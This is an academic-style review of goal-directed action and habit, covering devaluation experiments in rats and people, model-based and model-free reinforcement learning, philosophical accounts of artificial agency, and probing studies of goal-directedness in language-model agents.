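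Longer training can even make an action more sensitive to devaluation. Hu and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which, after moderate training, devaluation affected rats rewarded about every 15 seconds but not those rewarded about every 45 seconds. After further training, it affected both groups. The proposed explanation is that infrequent rewards follow presses less closely, so rats take longer to learn what pressing does. If so, insensitivity early in training may mean that a rat has not yet learned what its action produces, not that it has formed a habit.

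Differences in hunger may account for some of the disagreement between laboratories. *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior during Acquisition* found that the severity of food restriction affected mice's behaviour at least as much as the reinforcement schedule did.

The original overtraining effect still appears in some recent work. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink while a device held their heads still. After the same initial training, the mice spent either two or seven days on a schedule that rewarded a press every 30 seconds on average. The mice with two days of training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had been earning than after drinking another flavour. The mice with seven days pressed about equally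 in both cases. The experimenters then gave drinks automatically every 20 seconds, but restarted the 20-second wait whenever a mouse pressed. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

Manusky and colleagues also inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, the region that supports habits, in some of the overtrained mice. These mice again adjusted both to devaluation and to the schedule on which pressing delayed the drink. Their adjustment to devaluation suggests that, like the rats that recovered late in extinction, they still knew what pressing had produced. Perez and Dickinson's theory can account for this if overtraining lowers the estimated correlation without reducing it to zero. But it then predicts that mice without the habit's contribution will press much less overall, even for a drink they still want.

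## Model-based planning in animals and artificial agents

When Manusky and colleagues inhibited the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained mice, the animals' pressing again depended on the drink's value, so their brains had evidently kept a second way of controlling the same action. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan asked why an animal should have two ways of choosing what to do, and which it should use when they would lead to different actions. They drew their answer from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from rewards which actions to take.

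### Planning and stored values

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is how much reward the system can expect if it takes that action. A model-based system works this out each time it chooses. It has a model of its environment, which represents how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and it combines these probabilities with what the outcomes are worth now. For an action that leads directly to an outcome, the calculation is:

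value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × present value of the outcome)

A model-free system stores one number for each action in each situation. The number summarises how much reward has followed that action in the past, but not what the reward was. Daw and colleagues call this caching.

Suppose a rat can press a lever, which brings sugar with probability 0.5, or pull a chain, which brings a pellet with probability 0.5. The rat values sugar and pellets at 1 each. It then learns, away from the lever and chain, that sugar disgusts it, and the value of sugar falls to 0.

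| | Value of pressing for sugar | Value of pulling for pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems, before devaluation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model-based system, after devaluation | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Model-free system, after devaluation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The stored value changes only when the rat presses again and experiences the result:

new stored value = old stored value + learning rate × (reward received − old stored value)

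If the learning rate is 0.1, the next press lowers the stored value to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.45, and the press after that lowers it to 0.405. Pulling the chain also earns nothing in an extinction test, so its stored value falls in the same way. A model-free rat would gradually give up both actions without favouring the one that used to earn pellets.

The model-based calculation is close to a mathematical version of the criterion. The probabilities correspond to the causal belief and the present values to the desire, and they multiply, as in the associative-cybernetic model. The calculation also explains why contingency matters. If sugar is the only outcome and pressing takes no effort, then:

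value of pressing − value of not pressing = [P(sugar given press) − P(sugar given no press)] × value of sugar

The part in square brackets is the contingency. When free sugar reduces it to zero, the rat has no reason to press, however much it likes sugar. Drummond and Niv (2024) make a similar point about Tolman's theory, which predicts that behaviour depends on both the outcome's value and the contingency. But a model-free rat would also adjust to free sugar once it had enough experience to store the same value for pressing and not pressing. The contingency test therefore separates the two systems less well than an extinction test after devaluation.

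Getting food usually takes more than one action, since the rat has to press the lever and then go to the food cup. For such sequences, Daw and colleagues define the value of an action in terms of the values of the actions that could come next:

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of [T(s, a, s′) × highest Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The last term is the value of the best action available in s′. At the end of a sequence, Q is the value of the outcome. If pressing delivers a pellet with probability 0.5 and the pellet is worth 1, then going to the cup when a pellet is there is worth 1 and pressing is worth 0.5.

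A model-based system works backwards through these steps, so if the pellet becomes worthless, pressing and going to the cup both lose their value immediately. A model-free system has to repeat the sequence to update its stored values. Finding a disgusting pellet lowers the value of going to the cup, and only a later press lowers the value of pressing.

Planning takes more time and computation than looking up a stored value (Kool, 2018), and it can introduce errors at each step. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain tracks how uncertain each method's estimate is and uses the more certain one.

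In simulations by Daw and colleagues, the model-based system's estimates were more certain early in training because it used each experience more efficiently. With further training, the model-free system took control of lever pressing. It did not take control of going to the cup, which is only one step from the food, or of either action when two actions earned two foods. The result with two actions matches the finding that overtrained rats with a choice of two actions remain sensitive to devaluation. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about going to the cup is less persuasive.

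The simulations divide training into separate trials, so they do not explain why ratio and interval schedules differ, which the rate-correlation theory was designed to do. Also, only one system determines an action's value at a time in the simulations, though Daw and colleagues mention that the two systems' values could be averaged.

Their view is that tasting a food in a new state of need only removes uncertainty about its value. This predicts that rats with damage to the model-free system should adjust without tasting the food, because no stored value competes with the planner. If Dickinson and Balleine are right that tasting sets the value, these rats should still need to taste it.

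### Where the two distinctions come apart

Goal-directed action and habit correspond only roughly to model-based and model-free control. Some systems fall between model-based and model-free control, and some model-based systems do not meet the criterion for goal-directed action.

One intermediate system uses the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. It stores how often each situation tends to follow each action, giving less weight to later ones. To evaluate an action, it multiplies these frequencies by the situations' current values. If sugar loses its value, every action that usually leads to sugar loses value at once, so the system passes a devaluation test.

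The successor representation does less well when the causal links change. Suppose pressing a left lever opens a corridor to sugar, and pressing a right lever opens a corridor to pellets. An experimenter then swaps the foods and puts the rat directly into each corridor, so that it discovers the swap without pressing anything. A planner that wants sugar would now press the right lever, but the successor representation will keep connecting the left lever with sugar until the rat has made new trips starting from the levers.

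| System | What it stores | When a food loses value | When the corridors swap foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | What each step leads to, and what the outcomes are worth | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |
| Successor representation | Which situations usually follow each action, and what they are worth | Adjusts at once | Adjusts after new trips from the levers |
| Model-free | One value for each action | Adjusts after new trips | Adjusts after new trips |

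In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changes in reward than to changes in which states followed which. This suggests that people rely partly on something like a successor representation.

A rat with a successor representation arguably still meets the criterion. It presses the left lever because it represents sugar as following from that action and wants sugar now. Its representation is out of date, but people also act on outdated beliefs. The more serious doubt is whether the representation is about causes. It records what has usually followed pressing, given what the rat usually does next, and this can differ from what pressing makes possible. The two differ little with an ordinary lever, because food follows a press almost directly. Devaluation tests with levers therefore cannot show which of the two representations a rat has.

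A model-based system can also fail the desire criterion. Daw and colleagues point out that planners often search only part of the way and use stored values for the rest. A rat might foresee that pressing a lever will put a pellet in the cup, and then rely on the value it stored for that situation when it was hungry. It would press even if pellets now disgusted it. The rat uses a causal model, but the outcome's present value has no influence on its action.

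Researchers have also tested for planning with a task that people or animals can repeat many times. In the usual version, a person chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a green room 70% of the time and a blue room 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. The chance of finding a reward in each room changes slowly. Suppose the person chooses A, ends up in the blue room and finds a reward there. A simple model-free system would choose A again, because that choice was just rewarded. A planner would switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to the blue room.

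*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, treats sensitivity to such transitions as evidence that agents simulate outcomes with a model. Akam, Costa and Dayan showed in 2015 that this inference can be mistaken, because model-free learning can produce the same behavior. If a system treats the place of the last reward as part of its current situation, it can learn two rules, to choose B after a reward in the blue room and A after a reward in the green room. It would then switch just as a planner does, without representing where either option leads. This is a particular worry with animals, because their long training gives them time to learn such rules.

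Combining goals may be harder to imitate. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) imagine a rat that has learned one route to a large cheese and a small blue one, and another to the large cheese and a small pink one. If the rat wants all three, averaging the two routes might take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route.

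Equating habits with model-free control is also doubtful. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits need not involve stored values. On their account, an action becomes habitual because the animal repeats it, whether or not reward follows. If a habit's strength is 0.5 and each repetition moves it a tenth of the way towards 1, one more lever press raises it to 0.55 even if the press produces no food. Reward matters indirectly, because a rat that wants food repeats the actions that produce it.

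If this is right, model-free control is neither goal-directed action nor habit. A model-free rat compares actions by how much reward has followed them, which is more than responding to a stimulus. But it does not represent what the reward was, so it fails the belief criterion. A rat could therefore fail a devaluation test through at least two different mechanisms, and researchers would need to find out whether its behaviour depends on past reward or just on repetition.

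### Reinforcement learners as agents

Computer scientists call any system that learns by reinforcement an "agent". Butlin, who argued that hunger is not a desire, has examined whether such systems really are agents.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system can meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's conditions for action without pursuing any goal. On Dretske's theory, a bird's pecking at red pellets is an action if the bird has an internal state that correlates with red pellets, and it has learned to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation. Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels images. It meets the same conditions, since it learns to output "panda" when it is in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas.

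In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. During training, AlexNet receives the correct label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner's outputs do affect what it encounters next, and its learning method takes this into account. Butlin's example is DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. If a move earned no points itself but led to a position where DQN could score highly, DQN could learn to make that move because of the later reward. Butlin considers this enough for minimal agency.

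DQN does not meet the criterion, however. It is model-free, so it represents how good a move is but not what the move leads to. If hitting a target began to lose points instead of earning them, DQN would keep hitting it until new experience had lowered the stored values.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a stronger claim about systems that use a model to search forward through the possible results of their actions. The argument is roughly as follows:

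1. Such a system represents which situations would follow from its actions and how valuable those situations are.
2. It uses this information to choose what to do.
3. Given its goals, the facts that it represents count in favour of the action it chooses.
4. It therefore acts on the basis of facts that count in favour of its action, which is a way of acting for reasons.

Like Heyes and Dickinson's argument about rats, this relies on the idea that the content of a system's states both makes its action rational and helps to produce it. But Heyes and Dickinson tried to infer these states from behaviour, while programmers can often see them by inspecting a planning program.

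*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a stricter account of agency itself, in which something is an agent because it can model the outcomes its actions would have. This would exclude DQN and any animal that had only habits and Pavlovian responses.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of setting a single threshold for it. The dimensions are how goal-directed a system is, how far it acts without prompting, how directly it affects the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. A system can score high on some and low on others. For example, a program that plays a video game may act without prompting, but it affects only a virtual world.

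Dung also distinguishes degrees of goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps predict its behaviour, which is similar to Dennett's view. All living things qualify, including bacteria that avoid harmful substances. A pocket calculator does not, because it has no state that it seeks out or maintains. The higher level is close to the psychological criterion. It requires the system to represent the values of outcomes separately from how its actions lead to them, and to use both in choosing what to do.

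Dung accepts that Butlin's planners can reach the higher level but doubts that they therefore act for reasons. The human motor system may also calculate the results of possible movements, using states that the person cannot reflect on or experience. If such calculation were enough, those movements would be intentional actions. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether simpler systems could have reasons in some other way.

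This disagreement is largely about what "acting for reasons" should require. The criterion requires that the causal belief and present value produce the action, but not that the agent reflect on them. A rat could therefore meet the criterion and still not act for reasons in Dung's sense.

The criterion is also stricter than Butlin's argument because it applies only to learned actions. If programmers give a chess program the rules and a way of scoring positions, it can search forward without having learned what its moves do. When a rat presses a lever for food, learning is evidence that the causal relation between pressing and food controls the pressing. We can read the chess program's code, so we do not need that evidence and it is reasonable to relax the requirement. According to Dung, however, Butlin holds that sensitivity to instrumental relations counts towards agency only if the system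 has learned them.

### Definitions based on behaviour

Some computer scientists define goal-directedness without referring to a system's internal workings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's approach by measuring how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or right. It moves towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. To get its score, we first find the best prediction that treats the mouse as wanting cheese with some level of competence and otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. This prediction also gives a probability of 0.8. We then compare the average logarithm of the probability that each prediction assigns to what the mouse does:

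score = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 if nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets the cheese.

A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make such scores negative. Without that change, a chick that always chased the cup in Hershberger's reversed runway would score as highly for getting food as one that always backed away.

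We can apply the same measure to the three explanations of lever pressing. Suppose that a rat either presses or does not on each occasion, and that pressing is the better choice when it values the food and the worse choice when the food disgusts it. Suppose too that the lever loses all its attraction when the food becomes disgusting. The scores are:

| Why the rat presses | Score if the food is always valued | Score if the food is disgusting half the time |
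|---|---|---|
| It believes that pressing brings food and wants food | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The lever attracts it as a signal for food | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The sight of the lever triggers a habit | 0.69 | 0 |

In ordinary training, all three rats get the maximum score. Including occasions when the food has lost its value reveals which rat is acting from habit, because that rat presses every time, so its supposed goal predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss would. But the measure still gives the same score to the rat that is attracted to the lever and the rat that believes pressing brings food. An experimenter could distinguish these two by changing what pressing does, but the definition does not require this. It counts any system as goal-directed if its behaviour fits the goal well enough, whatever produces that behaviour.

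Other definitions depend on how a system would respond to a change in what its actions do. The online essay *agency from a causal perspective* treats adaptation as the most important feature of agency because goal-directed agents do things for reasons. In 2023, Kenton and colleagues defined agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition resembles a contingency test, which a system can also pass without a causal belief.

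Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on choices that an observer makes. The observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as the source of an action, a meaningful goal and adapting. Goals pose a particular problem because we can describe any behaviour as pursuing one. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock rolling downhill has the goal of rolling downhill.

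The psychological criterion excludes the rolling rock because it requires a particular internal cause, and nothing in the rock represents rolling as a way of getting to the bottom. Abel and colleagues could reply that choosing this requirement is itself a choice of frame. It is, but the result is not arbitrary, because once we ask whether a causal belief and a present value produce a rat's pressing, the answer depends on the rat. We also have reason to ask this, since explaining the pressing by a belief and a desire commits us to claims about its causes.

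Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that looking inside a system does not settle what its goal is. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop it being hungry. Researchers would face the same ambiguity if they examined the mouse's internal states.

Devaluation experiments can reduce this ambiguity. If a rat that no longer wants sugar presses less for sugar but still works for pellets, it was not pressing just to get any food. The pressing clearly depends on a goal, but an experiment can separate only the outcomes that the experimenter varies. This result does not show whether the rat wanted the sweetness, the texture or the calories.

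### Language-model agents

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Programmers can turn one into a language agent by adding software that stores memories, repeatedly prompts the model to choose an action and carries out its choices. The agent's goals are often written into the text the model receives. This makes a stated goal easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether the statement functions as a desire.

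According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin argued in 2024 that many language agents are agents but probably do not yet have desires. One of his conditions is that an agent's process for selecting actions must have the function of finding actions that serve its goals. A language model's original function is to predict words. Training may also have given it the function of working out how to achieve a stated goal, but that is an empirical question.

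In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use the abilities they have. A model that fails a task may lack the necessary skill or may not be using it, so they estimated each model's abilities separately and compared its performance with the best it could do given those abilities. They found that goal-directedness in this sense differs from performance and is fairly consistent across tasks. This behavioural test helps in interpreting failures, but it leaves open what causes the successes.

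Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small model, to move one square at a time through a grid with walls to reach a goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key.

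The model also moved towards useless keys. When the researchers removed the door, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. This is a little like a rat's attraction to a lever that signals food, since the model moved towards the key whether or not collecting it helped.

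To see what the model represented, they trained small classifiers, or probes, to reconstruct the grid from its internal activity. The best probes identified the contents of about 70% of squares and usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the matches may be coincidence, though, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid.

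The probes could also partly predict the model's moves. They identified its next move 66% of the time from its activity just after reasoning (chance was 25%). They got all of its next five moves correct 7% of the time from its activity before reasoning (chance was about 0.1%).

But the criterion requires a representation to help produce the action, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the goal or the model's own position was different. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. The first is much like showing the model another grid, and the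 second is close to replacing its decision. So the experiment did not establish that the decoded map guides the model's moves.

A map of where things are is different from a belief about what an action causes. The study supports the view that the model has information it would need for goal-directed action, but it does not directly test either condition, because the researchers did not test how the model represents the effects of moving or change how much reaching the goal was worth.

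*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a similar way to test whether a represented state affects choices. It concerns the difference between a gambling loss that is still on paper and one that the gambler has realised by settling up. The experimenters ask a model to choose its next bet, check whether they can decode the type of loss from its activity, and then push the activity in the decoded direction to see whether the bet changes. The same steps could test the belief criterion, with the decoded state representing what an action leads to.

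The desire criterion is also difficult to test in language agents. The simplest test would be to tell an agent that the prize it has been working for is now worthless. The agent would probably stop working for it, but it might only be extrapolating from its training text, which contains many descriptions of people who stop pursuing things they no longer want. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, raise this problem for studies that describe machines as anxious, addicted or helpless. They reviewed 43 such studies and found that none had ruled out this explanation.

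A model that extrapolates from text could still have a belief and a desire, because it might predict what a person would do by representing both. But its behaviour alone would not show that it did. Schulz and Scheuber regard states that result from the consequences of a machine's own actions as better evidence than states that the text describes. For states that come from training, they recommend comparing the trained model with an untrained copy that only reads an account of the training. If the copy behaves the same way, the effect may depend on the description alone.

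In a devaluation test of this kind, experimenters would train an agent to use two software tools that produce different results, without naming or describing the rewards. They would then lower the value of one result through separate experience and see which tool the agent chose before it had used either again. To test the belief criterion too, they would need to identify the agent's representation of what each tool produces and show that changing this representation changes which tool the agent chooses.

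## What a failed devaluation test shows in people

Unlike a rat, a person in a devaluation test can say what an action earns and whether the outcome is still worth having. This makes it easier to find out why someone fails the test, but researchers have often drawn conclusions from the failure alone. Suppose a woman learns to press a key for chocolate, eats chocolate until she seems to want no more, and then presses as often as before. The usual conclusion is that her pressing has become a habit. But there are other possibilities:

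- She still wants the chocolate, perhaps to take home.
- She has forgotten which key earned chocolate, or never learned it.
- She is acting on an outdated belief, for example because she missed an announcement that chocolate now costs her points.
- She is pressing for another reason, such as pleasing the experimenter, finishing the task or relieving boredom.
- She knows what the key earns and no longer wants it, but fails to put the two together.

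These possibilities matter more when the devaluation is weak. Suppose 100 people take the test, and the 20 who press out of habit all fail it. If 30 of the other 80 still want chocolate after the meal, they will fail too. Only 20 of the 50 failures would then be due to habit.

### What people know about their actions

In 2007 de Wit, Dickinson and others used a task in which people could learn to respond correctly without learning which outcome each response produced. Volunteers saw a box with a fruit on the front and pressed a left or right key. The correct key opened the box, revealed a fruit inside and earned points. In a conflict condition, each fruit appeared on the front of one box and inside another, and the two boxes required opposite keys. For example, a coconut on the front might require the right key, which revealed a cherry, while a cherry on the front required the left key, which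 revealed a coconut.

Someone who remembered that the left key earned coconuts would be inclined to press left on seeing a coconut, but left was the wrong key. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, note that learning what each action earns is a disadvantage in problems like this. It is easier to learn only which key goes with which front.

The experimenters then told the volunteers that some fruits were now worthless, and asked them to press the key that had earned a still-valuable fruit. The volunteers could do this for ordinary boxes but not reliably for the conflict boxes. They had apparently learned stimulus-response links for the conflict boxes. But presumably they had been pressing to earn points all along. If so, the value of the points controlled their pressing even though the value of the fruits did not.

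People can also fail a devaluation test even when they know what each action earns. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, Suetani, Baker and colleagues (2022) asked 34 healthy volunteers and 45 people with persistent psychosis to tilt a virtual vending machine left or right to earn two kinds of token. Training ended once a participant correctly answered six questions in a row about which direction earned which token. The experimenters then said that one token had been counterfeited and was worth less, and let participants tilt the machine without seeing any tokens.

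Suetani and colleagues classed 6 of the 34 healthy volunteers and 25 of the 43 patients they could classify as impaired. On average, the two groups remembered equally well which direction earned which token, and both lowered their ratings of the counterfeit token. Habit is an unlikely explanation after such short training. The impaired patients may have had trouble combining what they knew with what they wanted. However, they also lowered their ratings less, so weak devaluation may be part of the explanation.

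### The dispute over overtraining

If repetition turns actions into habits, longer training should make people less sensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues reported this in 2009. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos corn chips when abstract pictures appeared. One group of 16 trained for a day and another of 15 for three days. Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant. In an extinction test, where pressing earned no food, the one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

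De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training. The last two experiments were replications of the 2009 study outside a scanner:

| Action | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
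| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pressing a key for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Experimenters said that some coins now cost points |
| Pressing a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill |
| Pressing a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill |

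None of the experiments provided convincing evidence that longer training reduced the effect of devaluation. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials seemed less sensitive to devaluation than the group with 4, but the group with 96 did not. In the coin and food experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training length made no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it did.

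These results do not rule out that people form habits in this way. Participants in all five experiments still made some responses for the devalued outcome, and the training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which a new everyday habit took an average of 66 days to form.

The result of Tricomi's 2009 study also has a possible explanation that does not involve habit. Participants heard on the first day that they could stop pressing if they did not want any more of the food. The one-day group took the test that same day, but the three-day group took it two days later and may have forgotten the instruction. In the replications, everyone heard it again each day. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference is minor, but the two original groups still differed in more than the number of presses.

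Pool and colleagues also found no effect of training length in a study run at several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues found none in another scanner study. About two-thirds of participants in Pool's study responded roughly equally for the devalued and valued foods, however long they had trained. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that many people have one after a single day of training.

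Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of these people simply still wanted the food. Nobody had to eat what they earned during the test, and they may have expected to want it later. The method of classifying participants also made some look habitual when they were not. It used an index based on rates of pressing before and after devaluation:

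index = (valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

Suppose one person presses twice a second for each food, then slows to once a second for the devalued food only. The index is (2 − 2) − (1 − 2) = 1. Another person presses once every five seconds for each food, then stops pressing for the devalued food only. The index is (0.2 − 0.2) − (0 − 0.2) = 0.2. The second person looks less sensitive to value despite having completely stopped pressing for the devalued food. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people like the second person in their data.

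They repeated the experiment with 107 students and replaced the food with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that earned money. After one or three days of training, they told the students that one of the two would now lose them money. The length of training again made no difference to how much devaluation reduced pressing. But this time 71 of the 107 students adjusted strongly, and many of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. Strong adjustment was more common after three days (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what we would expect if repetition had made the students less sensitive to value.

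This is good evidence that the form of devaluation affects how many people look habitual. However, the experiment changed both the reward and the way it lost value, and an explicit warning about losing money may also encourage people to think about what they are doing. The experiment had no comparison group that ate its fill.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found that people adjusted less if they still liked the devalued outcome. The correlation was 0.32 in their study, 0.20 in data from several laboratories and about 0.28 in the later scanner study. These modest correlations suggest that weak devaluation explains some of the failures. They do not rule out habit, because Perez and Dickinson's additive theory predicts that people who like the food more will press more even if everyone's habits are equally strong.

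At least one newer method has produced the expected effect of overtraining. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a game-like phone app made people less sensitive to devaluation. Using an app in daily life is more like forming an ordinary habit than attending a few laboratory sessions is. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the most engaged users were more likely to remain goal-directed even though they had more training and more rewards.

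### Stress

Other researchers have tried to produce habitual responding by weakening goal-directed control. Schwabe and Wolf reported in 2009 that people stressed before learning a task later ignored the devaluation of a food. In 2010 they applied the stress after both learning and devaluation, so it could not have affected what people learned. Stressed people again chose the action for the devalued food more than unstressed people did. To cause stress, the experimenters had participants hold a hand in ice-cold water for up to three minutes while someone watched critically and filmed them.

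*Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* reports close replications of both studies, with 80 and 95 participants. Stress raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone cortisol, but it did not make people's choices less sensitive to value. In both replications, even the unstressed participants did not favour the valued food over the devalued one, so there was no goal-directed pattern for stress to disrupt.

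The participants' ratings suggest that the meal may not have reduced their desire for the matching drink enough to change their choices. In the first replication, people who had eaten their fill of oranges or chocolate pudding still rated the matching drink at 76 to 79 out of 100, not reliably lower than the other drink. Nearly 80% of them could name the symbol that had led to each drink, so ignorance was not the main problem. In the second replication, the meal did make one drink slightly less pleasant than the other, but the unstressed participants still did not choose selectively.

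In 2023, Buabang and colleagues used a stronger form of devaluation, making the outcome taste bad, and both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* reports two more experiments, each with a different method of causing stress, and neither made responses more habitual. Schwabe and Wolf's effect may still occur under particular conditions, but stress alone is not enough reason to attribute a failed test to habit.

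### Time pressure

In Tricomi's task, people can take as long as they like to respond, so they may have time to suppress a habit. Hardwick and colleagues reduced this time in a 2019 study, which Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*. Volunteers learned to press a different key for each of four symbols. One group practised until they reached a set standard, which took at least 20 trials, and another completed 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols.

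After extended practice, people often pressed the old key when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare. With more time, they pressed the new key. People with less practice did not show this effect. A lasting wish to press the old key does not easily explain the errors, because the same people pressed the correct key when they had time.

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Luque and colleagues, 2020), practice affected how quickly people responded rather than what they chose. People gave cookies to one of two aliens in exchange for diamonds worth different numbers of points. When some diamonds lost their value, the best choice of alien changed. After three days of practice, but not after one, people were slower when they had to switch from the choice they had learned, although they rarely chose wrongly. The old response apparently came to mind and they had to overcome it.

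These are probably the best laboratory demonstrations that practice can make a response hard to replace. But Hardwick's test changed which key was correct and did not devalue an outcome. The volunteers may have learned which key was correct for each symbol, and after 4,000 trials this belief may have come to mind faster than the new one. Their errors would then result from an outdated belief that they had too little time to correct.

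### The view that habits are goal-directed

Psychologists including Jan De Houwer, Agnes Moors and Eike Buabang suspect that many apparent habits are goal-directed actions based on old information or aimed at goals the experimenter has not considered. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska similarly argued in 2020 that habitual behaviour serves goals.

Watson and colleagues discuss De Houwer's example of people who often eat popcorn at the cinema. In an earlier experiment, such people ate stale popcorn at the cinema but not in a meeting room, which looks like a response triggered by the cinema. De Houwer suggested that they may instead believe that popcorn, even when stale, completes a trip to the cinema. In that case, making the popcorn stale reduces the value of its taste but not the value of completing the trip, which is their reason for eating it.

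Watson and colleagues reply with a more familiar example of a mistake, in which someone sets out to visit a friend at the weekend and drives to work instead. The driver doesn't want to be at work and knows where the friend lives, so Watson and colleagues conclude that something other than the driver's current goal must have caused the wrong turn. The example is strong, but a defender of De Houwer's view could say that the familiar road briefly made getting to work the driver's goal again.

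Bennett objected to inventing a new belief and desire for each act, and his objection applies to this defence. If researchers can always propose another goal after the fact, no failed test could count against goal-directed control. Anyone who proposes a goal should therefore be able to say how the action would change if the person gave up that goal, and explanations by habit should meet the same requirement.

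Supporters of the dual-process view, which holds that habits and goal-directed actions have separate causes, have some direct evidence of links between stimuli and responses. In an experiment that Colwill published in 1994, rats learned to poke their noses into a hole during one signal and pull a handle during another. Both responses earned the same food. The rats then learned, without any signals, that nose poking and lever pressing both earned sugar, while handle pulling and chain pulling both earned polycose.

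When the signals returned, the signal for nose poking affected lever pressing, and the signal for handle pulling affected chain pulling. The signals had been followed by the same food, so a link between signal and food could not explain the difference. The nose-poking signal apparently made the rats think of nose poking and then of sugar, which the lever also earned. Watson and colleagues cite a similar 2007 finding in people. These experiments are evidence for links from stimuli to responses, but they do not show how often such a link makes people do something they no longer have any reason to do.

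Experimenters could separate the two views by varying the amount of practice while keeping people's beliefs and desires the same. For example, one group could practise a response 50 times and another 4,000 times before the experimenters changed what the response earned. Both groups would then have to show, under the same time pressure as in the test, that they knew the new outcome, and also show how much they wanted it. If the group with more practice still made more unwanted responses, an outdated belief or weak devaluation would be a poor explanation.

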